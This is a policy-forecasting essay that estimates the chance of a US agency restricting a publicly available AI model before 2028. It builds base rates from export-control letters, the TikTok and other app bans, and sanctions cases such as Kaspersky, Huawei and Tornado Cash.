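| May 2025 | Cadence, Siemens, Synopsys | Chip-design software for all of China | Withdrawn after 34 to 40 days |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreigners | Withdrawn after 18 days |

The first letter concerned a customer that BIS suspected of being a front for a Chinese military university. It appears in Department of Justice papers from a criminal case against Cadence, which pleaded guilty in July 2025, nearly four years after the letter. A similar letter about one foreign customer of an AI company could easily stay private for as long.

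The chip letters show that an official statement about how long a restriction will last may be a poor predictor of what happens. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its H20 chip would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Four months later officials approved sales of the chip in return for 15% of the proceeds. The licence requirement remained, so a question about whether Nvidia could sell the chip would have resolved differently from one about whether the restriction had ended.

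The May 2025 letters to Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys, which make chip-design software, are the best comparison for June 2026. The letters covered everyone in China instead of named customers. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) called this a novel use of such letters. The firm expected officials to broaden the controls if trade tensions with China grew, and perhaps to retract the letters if the two governments settled their dispute.

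BIS withdrew its letters restricting chip design software after China agreed to resume licences for exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and notice of its withdrawal on 2 July (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens, whose letter was dated 23 May, had restored its Chinese customers' access by 3 July (Hemmelgarn, 2025, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*). BIS withdrew restrictions on energy companies around the same time (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*).

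The official reason for the letters was the risk of military use, which the deal over magnets did not reduce. Trade talks are therefore relevant to forecasting the next letter, as are security incidents. Talks with China probably matter less for AI models than for chip-design software, because the main American chatbots are not offered in China and the US government would have little access to take away. A trade dispute with Europe or India would matter more, because the chatbots are available there.

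### Rates from the record

Eight software controls were published in the 8.3 years since August 2018, or about one a year. The formula used for AI orders gives a 64% chance of at least one more during the model question's 1.07-year window. Two of the eight were specifically about AI, which gives a 26% chance of another AI-specific control in that window.

None of the eight named a company or product. The model question excludes general rules, so these eight add almost nothing to its probability. A customer who could lose access through a rule on all models above some threshold needs a separate forecast, which could start from the 26%.

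Of the letters, only the three from May 2025 and the one from 2021 concerned software other than AI models. If that software had been an AI model on sale to the public, the May 2025 letters would have met the model question's criteria, but the 2021 letter would not have, because it became public too late. Counting the three May 2025 letters as one decision gives one comparable event in 8.3 years, or 0.12 a year. This is about half the 0.25 a year from the direct count of US orders against AI models.

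A forecaster can combine the two records by letting the chip-design letters replace the invented half event in the earlier formula. Because chip-design tools resemble AI models only partly, it seems reasonable to give this record half weight, which means adding 0.5 events and 4.15 years to the direct count of one event in 4.0 years:

1 − (8.15 / 9.22)^1.5 = 17%

The estimate falls from 30% to 17%. The choice of weight has a modest effect, since full weight gives 15% and no weight gives 21%. Including the 2021 letter at half weight gives 22%, which is closer to the chance of any order, public or not. All of these figures assume that officials worry about AI models about as much as they worried about other software, which probably understates their concern about models with strong hacking skills.

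Officials reversed letters much more often than published rules. They withdrew two of the five letters within a year and eased another by approving sales. They formally withdrew none of the eight published rules within a year, though they abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in practice after four months. The true share of letters reversed may be lower, because the letters that made the news are probably the ones that hurt large companies, which had the most reason to lobby for a reversal.

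### Where the comparison with encryption fails

American officials could not disable copies of PGP that were already abroad. The chip-design letters had a partial effect, because programs already installed in China kept running but could no longer get updates or repairs. Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5 only through the company's servers, and they lost access within hours.

This difference makes orders against hosted models more attractive to officials than controls on encryption were. An order to one company takes effect immediately for all users, and the company can restore access just as quickly. Forecasters should therefore expect more orders against hosted models, and much shorter ones, than the encryption record implies. Unlike chip buyers, users of hosted models can't prepare by stockpiling before a control begins.

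Encryption also suited a general rule better than AI models do. Officials could read a product's key length in its specification, and it didn't change after release. A model's usefulness to hackers is harder to measure, and someone may find a way past its filters soon after release. The AI Diffusion Rule used training computation as a substitute, but that is a poor guide to whether a model's safeguards work. Officials who learn of a flaw in one model are more likely to write to a specific company than to issue a general rule.

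Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are much closer to PGP. An order could stop the developer from publishing new versions or make American hosting companies drop the model, but the risk that a user who already has a copy would lose access is close to zero. The government is more likely to respond with a general rule on future releases.

A developer fighting such a rule would probably cite Bernstein and Junger, but those rulings are weaker precedent for model weights than for source code. The judges protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas. Model weights are billions of numbers that no one can read that way, so a court could accept both rulings and still treat the weights as a product rather than speech.

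## Base rates from app bans

Governments have blocked consumer apps far more often than AI models, and many of those apps already had millions of users. TikTok has the longest record, with American officials spending more than five years trying to ban it or force its sale to American owners.

### TikTok in the United States

On 6 August 2020 President Trump used emergency economic powers to order a ban on dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, a short-video app with about 100 million American users. He said that the Chinese government could obtain their data. Another order covered WeChat, a messaging app from the Chinese company Tencent. On 18 September the Commerce Department announced that app stores had to drop both apps two days later, and that American companies had to stop hosting TikTok or carrying its traffic from 12 November.

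None of these bans took effect. A judge in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban on free-speech grounds. Commerce gave TikTok another week because a deal with Oracle and Walmart looked close, and on 27 September Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban hours before the new deadline. He found that it probably violated the emergency act's exemptions for informational materials and personal communications. Legion LegalTech relied on the informational exemption in its challenge to the June 2026 letter. A judge in Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions due in November after TikTok creators sued, and President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021. Trump had also ordered ByteDance to sell its American business, but officials let the final deadline pass in December 2020 without enforcing it.

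Congress then passed a law that didn't depend on the emergency act. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed on 24 April 2024, gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. After that, app stores and hosting companies would face fines of up to $5,000 per user for keeping the app available. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025), the justices accepted that Congress could single out TikTok because of its scale, the sensitive data it collects and its "susceptibility to foreign adversary control".

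TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January, a few hours before the law took effect, and came back after 14 hours, according to *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026). The law did not require TikTok to shut out people who already had the app. Its hosts, however, risked fines for each user, with a theoretical maximum of $850 billion based on the figure of more than 170 million American users in Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). The blackout also took down other ByteDance products, including Marvel Snap, a card game made by a Californian studio and published by a ByteDance subsidiary. Although service returned for existing users, Apple and Google did not offer new downloads again until 13 February.

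Trump, who returned to office on 20 January, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then kept extending the pause until it had lasted a year, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. ByteDance signed a deal in December 2025 for a joint venture whose investors include Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX (NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025)). The deal also needed the Chinese government's approval, which it received, according to Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025). It closed on 22 January 2026. In August, six years after the first order, the White House also lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026).

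| Deadline | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2020 | App stores drop TikTok | Commerce postponed it by a week |
| 27 September 2020 | App stores drop TikTok | A judge blocked it |
| 12 November 2020 | American companies stop hosting TikTok | A judge had blocked it in October |
| 19 January 2025 | The 2024 law takes effect | TikTok went dark for 14 hours |
| 5 April 2025 | Pause in enforcement ends | Trump extended it |
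| 19 June 2025 | Pause ends | Trump extended it |
| 17 September 2025 | Pause ends | Trump extended it |
| 16 December 2025 | Pause ends | Trump had already set a later date |
| 23 January 2026 | Pause ends | The deal closed the day before |

Users lost access at one of these nine deadlines. This is less evidence than nine independent cases would provide, because the last five all depended on one president who wanted a deal, but the pattern is clear enough to use. Judges, officials and buyers had weeks or months before each deadline to find a way out, and they nearly always found one. The exception came two days after the Supreme Court ruled, when there was no time left and the old administration was leaving.

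A forecaster should treat a ban announced for a future date very differently from an order that takes effect on receipt, because the future date can be postponed. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had no such deadline. If Congress passed a law tomorrow banning DeepSeek in nine months, the TikTok record suggests that most users would probably still have access a month after the ban was due to start.

### Bans in other countries

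India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat, on 29 June 2020, two weeks after Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash. TikTok lost its roughly 200 million Indian users within days. The government cited national security and made the ban permanent in January 2021. By early 2022 it had banned more than 300 Chinese apps, and in August 2025 it denied reports that TikTok was coming back. Indian officials acted as quickly as Lutnick did, but they targeted a rival country's companies and had no domestic owner to negotiate with.

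Nigeria suspended Twitter in June 2021, two days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. The government said people were using Twitter to undermine the country. It lifted the ban about seven months later, on 13 January 2022 (Statista's *Where the Twitter Bird Is Caged*), after Twitter agreed to open a local office and pay Nigerian taxes.

On 30 August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered internet providers to block X, formerly Twitter. X had refused to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. It complied on both points, paid its fines and returned on 8 October. In December 2015 another Brazilian judge had ordered a 48-hour block on WhatsApp because it refused to hand over user data in a criminal case, according to Psiphon, which makes software for getting around blocks. Judges ordered at least four more blocks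 on WhatsApp or Telegram before the one on X, although higher courts quickly reversed several of them.

In September 2025, Nepal's government ordered telecoms companies to block social networks that had not registered with the state. UN Geneva (2026) counts 26 suspended platforms. TikTok had registered and remained available. On 8 September, police killed at least 19 people at protests against the ban and corruption. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. The ban lasted 5 days and 6 hours, according to Internet Society's *Coupures d'Internet*.

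Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and X within three weeks of invading Ukraine in 2022, and began restricting calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025. By early April 2026 only 5% of Telegram was reachable without a *VPN*, a service that disguises where a user is connecting from, according to OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026). Telegram still had over 94 million Russian users in the first quarter of the year, down about 1.5%, and at least 40% of Russians were using VPNs. In June Ynet's *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026) described people also carrying several phones to reach blocked services. By October WhatsApp's Russian audience on Android phones was growing for the first time since the blocks began, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026).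 A forecasting question could therefore count Telegram as "blocked" even though many Russians still use it.

### Counting blocked apps

A base rate has to cover countries where little happened as well as the famous bans, and several organisations publish counts that make this possible. Rosson and Anthonio's annual reports for the digital-rights group Access Now record 58 blocks on communication platforms in 27 countries in 2023, 77 in 37 countries in 2024, and 94 in 40 countries in 2025. Blocks on TikTok rose from 6 in 2023 to 10 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

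Surfshark's *Internet shutdowns in 2025* (2026) counts only 21 new restrictions on social media in 14 countries in 2025, and 18 in 7 countries in 2024. Much of the gap probably comes from blocks that started earlier. For example, Rosson and Anthonio's list for 2025 includes Latvia, which has blocked two Russian social networks since 2022. Surfshark's numbers are better for estimating how often governments impose a *new* block, and Access Now's are better for estimating how many users live under one.

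Surfshark's count also misses cases. Its *Internet shutdown tracker* reports no restrictions in Oceania since 2015, but Rosson and Anthonio record that police in Papua New Guinea shut down Facebook for two days in March 2025. The French government also blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, its Pacific territory, during riots in May 2024. TechRadar's *Government-imposed internet shutdowns cost over $7 billion in 2024* calls that block the first such restriction by a Western democracy.

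The count for 2026 is still partial. On 12 October 2026, Surfshark's tracker showed 29 of 196 countries and territories restricting social or messaging apps, 18 of them in Asia, 9 in Africa and 2 in Europe. Uganda ordered a block on social media around its January election (Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns*), and in October users in Azerbaijan lost access to TikTok, Instagram and X during protests over school rules on hijabs. According to Access Now's *When repression meets resistance*, 75 internet shutdowns of all kinds in 33 countries continued from 2025 into 2026, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier.

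These snapshots contain far more long blocks than short ones, because a ten-year ban appears in ten annual counts and a two-day ban usually appears in one. Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) finds that the blocks still in force have a median length of more than 900 days, although 95.4% of all the shutdowns it recorded ended within 30 days. A forecaster who treats the blocks now in force as typical will greatly overestimate how long new ones will last.

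Bans also cluster by region and time. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* reports that a country with no earlier shutdown had a 9.5% chance of imposing its first if a neighbour had one in the previous year, and about 1.0% otherwise. Neighbours often share a conflict or a political crisis, so imitation may explain only part of the difference. The three bans on Grok within six days fit this pattern. After one government bans a chatbot, a forecaster should raise the odds for nearby countries for a few weeks.

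### Rates by government, developer and reason

According to Surfshark's *Where has social media been restricted?*, an average of 12 countries a year have restricted social or messaging apps since 2020, and at least 44 have done so. That is a rate of 6% a year across all 196 countries and 27% a year among the 44, though the second figure has the same hindsight bias as Italy's rate for chatbots.

Region is a rough proxy for type of government. Since 2015, governments have restricted such apps in 29 of 49 Asian countries, 28 of 54 African countries and 5 of 44 European countries. Most permanent bans are in one-party states and dictatorships such as China, North Korea and Turkmenistan. Elected governments with weak courts tend to block apps for days around elections or protests.

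For established democracies a direct count works better. Since January 2015 the G7 countries have taken at least five actions that would have kept some members of the public off a named social or messaging app:

- The US Commerce Department's orders against TikTok and WeChat in September 2020.
- An Italian order in January 2021 that told TikTok to shut out users whose age it couldn't establish, after the death of a ten-year-old girl.
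- France's block on TikTok in New Caledonia in May 2024.
- A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in July 2024 that kept under-18s off NGL, an American app for anonymous messages.
- The American law that took effect against TikTok in January 2025.

Four of the five concerned TikTok, and only NGL was American. None rested on a company's refusal to obey a court.

The same formula as before converts these counts into probabilities for the 1.07-year window. The observation period starts in January 2015, when Surfshark's tracker begins. The first two rows use the simple hazard rate because they are based on many events.

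| Question for the next 1.07 years | Events and exposure | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| An average government restricts a social or messaging app | 12 of 196 countries a year | 6% |
| A government that has done so since 2020 does it again | 12 of 44 countries a year | 25% |
| A typical G7 government acts against one | 5 in 83.5 country-years | 7% |
| US federal action against a Chinese-owned app | 2 in 11.9 years | 19% |
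| US federal action against an American app | 1 in 11.9 years | 12% |
| A US agency order that meets the model question's other criteria | 1 in 11.9 years | 12% |

A typical G7 government looks as restrictive as the average government, but the G7 count includes orders that judges stopped and limits that covered only minors or one small territory. Across all seven countries, there was only one case in which most adults lost an app nationwide, and it lasted 14 hours. The American rows include NGL, a small app that only minors lost. Without that case, the chance of federal action against an American app falls to 4%.

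The last row counts only the Commerce orders of September 2020. It leaves out the 2024 law because the model question excludes acts of Congress, and the NGL order because a judge formally issued it. Counting NGL as an agency order would raise the figure from 12% to 19%.

Apps and chatbots differ most in the stated reasons for restricting them. Of the 21 new restrictions Surfshark counted in 2025, 9 followed political turmoil, 6 came around elections, 3 followed protests and 3 were based on internet laws. Surfshark has also recorded 429 disruptions to six large platforms since 2015, of which 20 (5%) concerned internet laws. The true share of legal cases is probably higher, because Surfshark looks for political cases and counts a single decision several times if it blocks several apps.

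Security bans usually involve a foreign owner and a dispute between two countries, as the bans in India and the United States did. Lithuania blocked two Russian networks in May 2025 under EU sanctions. G7 countries have had 2 security cases in 83.5 country-years, or about 0.02 per country per year.

Bans over unlawful content or harm to children are often popular with voters. Albania began a one-year ban on TikTok in March 2025 after one teenager killed another. Governments have rarely banned a social network over privacy alone. The nearest G7 case is the Italian order, in which the regulator used data-protection law to protect children.

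Companies can avoid most bans for disobedience by doing what officials or judges ask. Vietnam ordered a ban on Telegram in 2025 because the company had not cooperated on alleged crimes by its users, and Venezuela banned TikTok because it had not appointed a local representative. Brazilian courts issued at least six blocking orders in 11.9 years, or about one every two years. An AI company would face a serious risk of a block if it ignored a Brazilian judge, and a much lower risk if it appointed a lawyer in Brazil and answered the court's letters.

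### What carries over to AI models

Most of the political reasons for blocking an app depend on its network. Governments block Facebook or Telegram before protests because people use them to organise and to share videos of the police. ChatGPT can't put strangers in touch. None of the seven orders in the count of AI restrictions cited a protest, an election or political turmoil, although those reasons account for 18 of the 21 new social media restrictions that Surfshark recorded in 2025. A forecaster estimating the risk to a chatbot should therefore exclude most politically motivated app bans. Governments still have some political motive to block chatbots, because a chatbot can say things about a president that censors would not allow in a newspaper, as Turkey's action over Grok's posts showed.

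If only the legal cases carry over to AI, the rate falls to between 0.3% and 1.5% per country per year. The lower figure counts 5% of the 12 countries that restrict apps each year, and the higher one counts the three internet-law cases of 2025. Seven AI orders in four years across the members of the United Nations come to about 1%. The two records roughly agree for an ordinary country, which is some reassurance that the direct count of AI orders isn't badly off. But the reasons for the restrictions differ, since three of the seven AI orders rested on privacy law, which hardly features in the app bans.

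Governments will probably be more reluctant to ban an AI model than a video app because businesses rely on the model. A TikTok ban frustrates teenagers and hurts some advertisers, but a ban on a widely used model disrupts the work of software teams and customer-service desks. Harm to businesses doesn't always deter a government, however. OSW reports that 85% of Russian companies surveyed by an industry association called the effects of the internet restrictions critical or significant, yet President Putin continued the restrictions. Such complaints would count for more in a democracy, but they would also encourage officials to block a consumer chatbot and leave the business API alone.

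Banning a single chatbot disrupts users less than banning a social network such as WhatsApp, because they can switch to a rival in a minute without having to persuade their friends to move too. A government that dislikes one developer can therefore ban its chatbot with little political backlash, provided there are rivals. This probably applied to Grok in January 2026 and would apply to DeepSeek in the United States.

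The developer's nationality matters as much for models as for apps. App bans are a good guide to how other governments might restrict American models, which are foreign products there. They also suggest that the US government is more likely to restrict DeepSeek than Claude or ChatGPT. They offer no precedent for Lutnick's letter, which restricted a large domestic company's product.

That mismatch is a reason to give the app record only a little weight in the model question. At a quarter weight it adds 0.25 events and 2.98 years to the 1.5 events and 8.15 years from the direct count and the chip-design letters:

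1 − (11.13 / 12.20)^1.75 = 15%

Giving the app bans partial weight moves the estimate from 17% to 15%, and giving them full weight would move it to 12%. If the question covered only Chinese models, the TikTok and WeChat orders would deserve full weight and Lutnick's letter almost none.

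## Base rates from sanctions and blacklists on software

When the US government blacklists a company or sanctions a country, American firms have to stop supplying the target, including with software, so people can lose access to a program even if the order doesn't name it. *Inbound* measures keep Americans from using foreign products, as the TikTok orders tried to do, while *outbound* measures keep foreigners from getting American ones, as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did. Officials use the two against very different targets, so a single base rate for both would be misleading.

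### Huawei's phones

On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, to the Entity List along with 68 affiliates. American companies then needed a licence to supply it, and within days Google stopped sharing non-public software with Huawei. Huawei could still use Android's open-source core but lost the parts that Google licenses separately, including the Play Store, Gmail and Maps.

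On 20 May 2019 the US Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that let suppliers maintain phones already on the market, and it kept renewing the licence until August 2020. People who already owned a Huawei phone kept Google's apps, but buyers of the Mate 30, which came out that September, didn't get them. Google's apps weren't available in China anyway, so the restriction mainly affected customers in Europe and other foreign markets. Huawei is still on the Entity List more than seven years after it was added.

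A question about "an order against Android" would have resolved no, because the listing restricted a customer that bought Google's software among other things.

A listed customer of a hosted AI model could lose access the same day, whereas people who already owned a Huawei phone could keep using it. Whether the licence requirement covers remote use is the same unsettled question as in June, but few developers would risk continuing to serve a listed customer. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security's view that dealings "of any nature" with listed firms "carry a red flag".

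### Kaspersky and the supply-chain rules

The US Commerce Department's supply-chain rules on foreign adversaries' products took effect on 22 March 2021. The department has publicly used them to ban the products of one named company, Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus developer. Kaspersky had over 400 million users worldwide, according to the law firm Debevoise (2024). Federal agencies had already stopped using its products in 2017.

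The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives the dates:

| Date | Step | Days since referral |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2021 | The Justice Department asks Commerce for a review | 0 |
| 25 May 2022 | Commerce demands documents from Kaspersky | 273 |
| 5 October 2023 | Commerce sends Kaspersky its initial decision | 771 |
| 3 January 2024 | Kaspersky replies and offers safeguards | 861 |
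| 14 June 2024 | Commerce signs the ban | 1,024 |
| 20 July 2024 | Ban on new sales begins | 1,060 |
| 29 September 2024 | Ban on updates begins | 1,131 |

Commerce gave three reasons. Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the security services. Antivirus software runs at the core of the operating system, so the company's engineers could reach any file on a customer's computer. They could also plant malicious code or hold back protection against a new virus. Commerce based its decision on what Russia could do with the software and did not require proof of past misuse. It rejected Kaspersky's offer to change its American operations and staffing because the engineering would still have been in Russia.

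The first reason would apply almost unchanged to a Chinese chatbot, since Chinese law also obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services. The other two apply less to a chatbot in a web browser, which receives only what people type, but they apply well to coding agents that can read and change files on a user's machine. Developers are selling many more of these agents.

The Kaspersky ban applied to the seller, so customers could legally keep the program, but antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates. In September 2024 Kaspersky moved many of its American customers to another company's product, UltraAV, and some were surprised to find it on their computers.

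Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products* (2024) describes the Commerce Department's first ban under its rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS). No second ban on a named company has become public. News reports have described inquiries into at least six other companies: Alibaba's cloud business, Huawei, the router maker TP-Link and three Chinese telecoms carriers. Counting Kaspersky, that makes one ban from seven known investigations. The true share is probably lower, because Commerce keeps investigations confidential and the ones it drops early rarely reach the press. Commerce also used the rules in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars, but that was a general rule for a product category, not a ban on a named company.

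One ban in 5.7 years gives a 23% chance of another during the model question's 1.07-year window, by the same formula as before. The Kaspersky case was slow, which suggests a lower chance for any product that Commerce isn't already investigating. An investigation that opened on 7 December 2026 and took as long as the Kaspersky one would end in September 2029, nearly two years after the window closes. However, Commerce took only 43 days to issue the TikTok and WeChat bans of 2020, which used emergency powers.

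### Business software for Russia

On 12 June 2024 the US Treasury and Commerce departments issued restrictions on supplying American business software to Russia. From 12 September, the Treasury barred Americans from providing anyone in Russia with IT consulting, or with support and cloud services for business-management and design software. From 16 September, Commerce required a licence to export the software itself to Russia or Belarus. The measures covered software for planning, accounting, customer records and engineering drawings, and exempted many subsidiaries of American and allied companies. By then some large suppliers were already closing Russian corporate accounts because of a similar EU ban.

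Commerce restricted copies of the software, and the Treasury used emergency economic powers to restrict its remote use. This division fits Commerce's earlier opinions that serving customers from the cloud isn't an export. It also counts against the theory behind the June letter, because the government would have had less need to use the Treasury if Commerce could already control remote access through the export rules.

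A broad order cutting off a hostile country from American AI would probably look similar, covering a general category and giving a few months' notice. It wouldn't resolve the model question as yes, because it wouldn't name a model or developer.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency and pays it out again so that outsiders can't easily trace it. It runs on *smart contracts*, programs that work automatically on a blockchain, and its developers had given up the ability to change most of them. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its main sanctions list, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Americans could no longer legally use it, but nobody could switch it off, and people elsewhere kept using it.

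Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury with funding from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They lost in the trial court, but on 26 November 2024 an appeals court ruled for them. The emergency act lets a president block property in which foreigners have an interest, and the judges found that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, 956 days after listing it.

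This ruling wouldn't help a company like Anthropic or DeepSeek defend a hosted model, because the company owns the model and decides who may use it. It might help someone running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, because the developer can't take that copy back. The comparison is still imperfect, since developers usually claim legal rights in their weights and often attach licence terms.

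### Companies that went further than the order

Companies often over-comply with sanctions. On 5 August 2019 President Trump blocked American dealings with Venezuela's government. In October Adobe announced that it would close every account in the country on 28 October, including those of freelance designers with no connection to the state. It first told customers it couldn't give refunds. On the day of the deadline, Adobe said the US government had given it a licence to keep serving Venezuela.

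GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019. They lost private storage and paid features but could still use public projects. GitHub said it was complying with trade law. In January 2021 it announced that it had a licence to restore full service in Iran. In the Tornado Cash case, GitHub did more than the sanctions required when it removed the source code and suspended developers' accounts. It restored the code after the Treasury explained that Americans could still publish and discuss it.

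Penalties for supplying a blacklisted party are high enough to explain this caution. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* lists a $95 million penalty on Cadence for exporting chip-design software and hardware to firms on the Entity List.

Adobe and GitHub could limit the damage to particular countries, because a billing address or internet connection usually shows roughly where a customer is. Anthropic had no similar way to tell a customer's nationality. To estimate the chance that a company will shut out everyone, a forecaster should therefore ask whether the company can identify the people the order covers. An order limited to one country will rarely lead to a worldwide shutdown.

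### Entity List additions by year

The Entity List is the largest of these records. Harvard's Belfer Center counts 832 additions in the decade to 2020, about five times as many as in the decade before. The number of Chinese entities on the list rose from 218 in 2018 to 787 by the end of 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024).

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, publishes yearly totals in *Sanctions by the Numbers*. The table uses the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2026 row comes from Liang.

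| Period | Additions | Russian share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | 110 a year | | |
| 2022 | 524 | 71% | 13% |
| 2023 | 468 | 44% | 33% |
| 2024 | 523 | 28% | 50% |
| 2025 | 183 | 0% | About two-thirds |
| 2026, to 24 November | 7 | 0% | 0% (all based in South-East Asia) |

These totals count names, and a single decision can add dozens of them. Huawei's listing in 2019 added 69 names. The seven names added in 2026 all came from one case, about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. One of the seven was a Singapore firm owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

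Decisions are a better basis for a rate. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that officials made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. Then they stopped. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 29 entries on 8 October 2025, and the next addition came on 23 November 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. The gap was 411 days. If additions had kept arriving at random at the old rate, the chance of such a long gap would have been

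e^(−411 / 35) = e^(−11.7)

or about 1 in 125,000. The constant rate must therefore be wrong. Koren and Spicher trace the halt to the trade truce that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China reached in October 2025. The work behind the listings hadn't stopped: Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that a committee of several departments had approved more than 100 companies, DeepSeek among them, and Commerce hadn't published the names. Someone who had averaged the previous seven years would have been badly wrong for over a year.

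A rule can also change the number of restricted firms without adding names to the list. In September 2025 Commerce extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. CNAS cites an estimate that this would have raised the number of restricted Chinese parties from roughly 1,300 to over 20,000. Commerce suspended the rule under the same truce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027.

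An Entity List addition barely affects whether Americans can use the listed company's products. In January 2025 Commerce listed Zhipu, a Chinese developer of AI models. The listing made it harder for Zhipu to buy American chips and software, but Americans could still download its models. The model question excludes Entity List additions for this reason, and a high rate of them doesn't imply a high rate of bans.

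### What carries over to AI models

| Case | Direction | Target | Did the order name the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2019 | Outbound | A Chinese customer | No |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | Inbound | A service without a clear nationality | Yes |
| Kaspersky, 2024 | Inbound | A Russian developer | Yes |
| Business software, 2024 | Outbound | Customers in Russia | Only by category |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Outbound | An American developer's models | Yes |

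Before June 2026, outbound measures of this kind restricted particular customers or countries, which lost access to American software as a result. Officials named individual products when they wanted to keep foreign software away from Americans. Lutnick's letter was the first of these measures to treat an American company's own product as the danger and restrict nearly all its foreign users. The chip-design letters of 2025 came closer than the others, but they covered only China.

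The absence of domestic cases doesn't show that American developers are safe, because it reflects the design of the laws more than any restraint by officials. The Entity List covers foreign parties, the supply-chain rules require a foreign adversary, and the emergency act requires a foreign interest in the property or transaction. Officials mostly couldn't have used these tools against an American developer's service to Americans, and the June letter used a different power.

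The record is more useful for forecasting orders against foreign models. Since January 2015, Commerce has issued two sets of orders against software from rival states, one covering TikTok and WeChat and the other banning Kaspersky. Two events in 11.9 years give a 19% chance of another order against any type of rival-state software in the forecast window. If one in four such orders concerned an AI model, the chance of an order against a Chinese or other rival-state model would be about 5%.

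For the model question, which covers American and foreign models, the Kaspersky ban deserves the same quarter weight as the app bans. It adds 0.25 events and 1.43 years to the running count:

1 − (12.56 / 13.63)^2 = 15%

The estimate stays at 15%. Adding Tornado Cash at the same weight would raise it to 17%, but nobody owned most of that software, so it seems better to leave it out.

Of the 2 weighted events in the exponent, 1.5 come from the June letter and the chip-design letters, and 0.5 come from the app bans and Kaspersky. Applying the formula to each part gives about 12% for an order against an American model and about 4% for one against a foreign model. These add up to slightly more than the combined estimate of 15% because both could happen.

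Sanctions on individuals create a further risk that neither figure includes. According to CNAS, the Treasury added 1,764 people and organisations to its main list in 2025, including 15 judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court. Americans may not do business with anyone on the list, so a listed judge can lose access to every American chatbot at once, while the models remain available to other users.

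## Adjusting the rate for present conditions and warnings

The model question asks whether a US agency will restrict a publicly available model before 2028, and past cases suggest a chance of about 15%. Most of those cases date from years when models were weaker, the US government had no review of new releases, and different people ran the relevant offices. A forecaster in December 2026 might adjust the 15% for lasting changes in how governments deal with AI or for news that an order is coming, though the news is easier to overrate.

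### What was visible before June 2026

Amazon's warning to the White House triggered the order against Fable 5 about a day later. Only insiders knew of the warning at the time, because the press didn't report it until the models had gone offline.

Several warning signs were public before the export order, but none showed when it would come. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" on 27 February, Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, and President Trump signed an executive order on testing new models on 2 June. A forecaster who took the Pentagon dispute as a sign that an order would come within a week would have been wrong for fourteen weeks before being right in the fifteenth.

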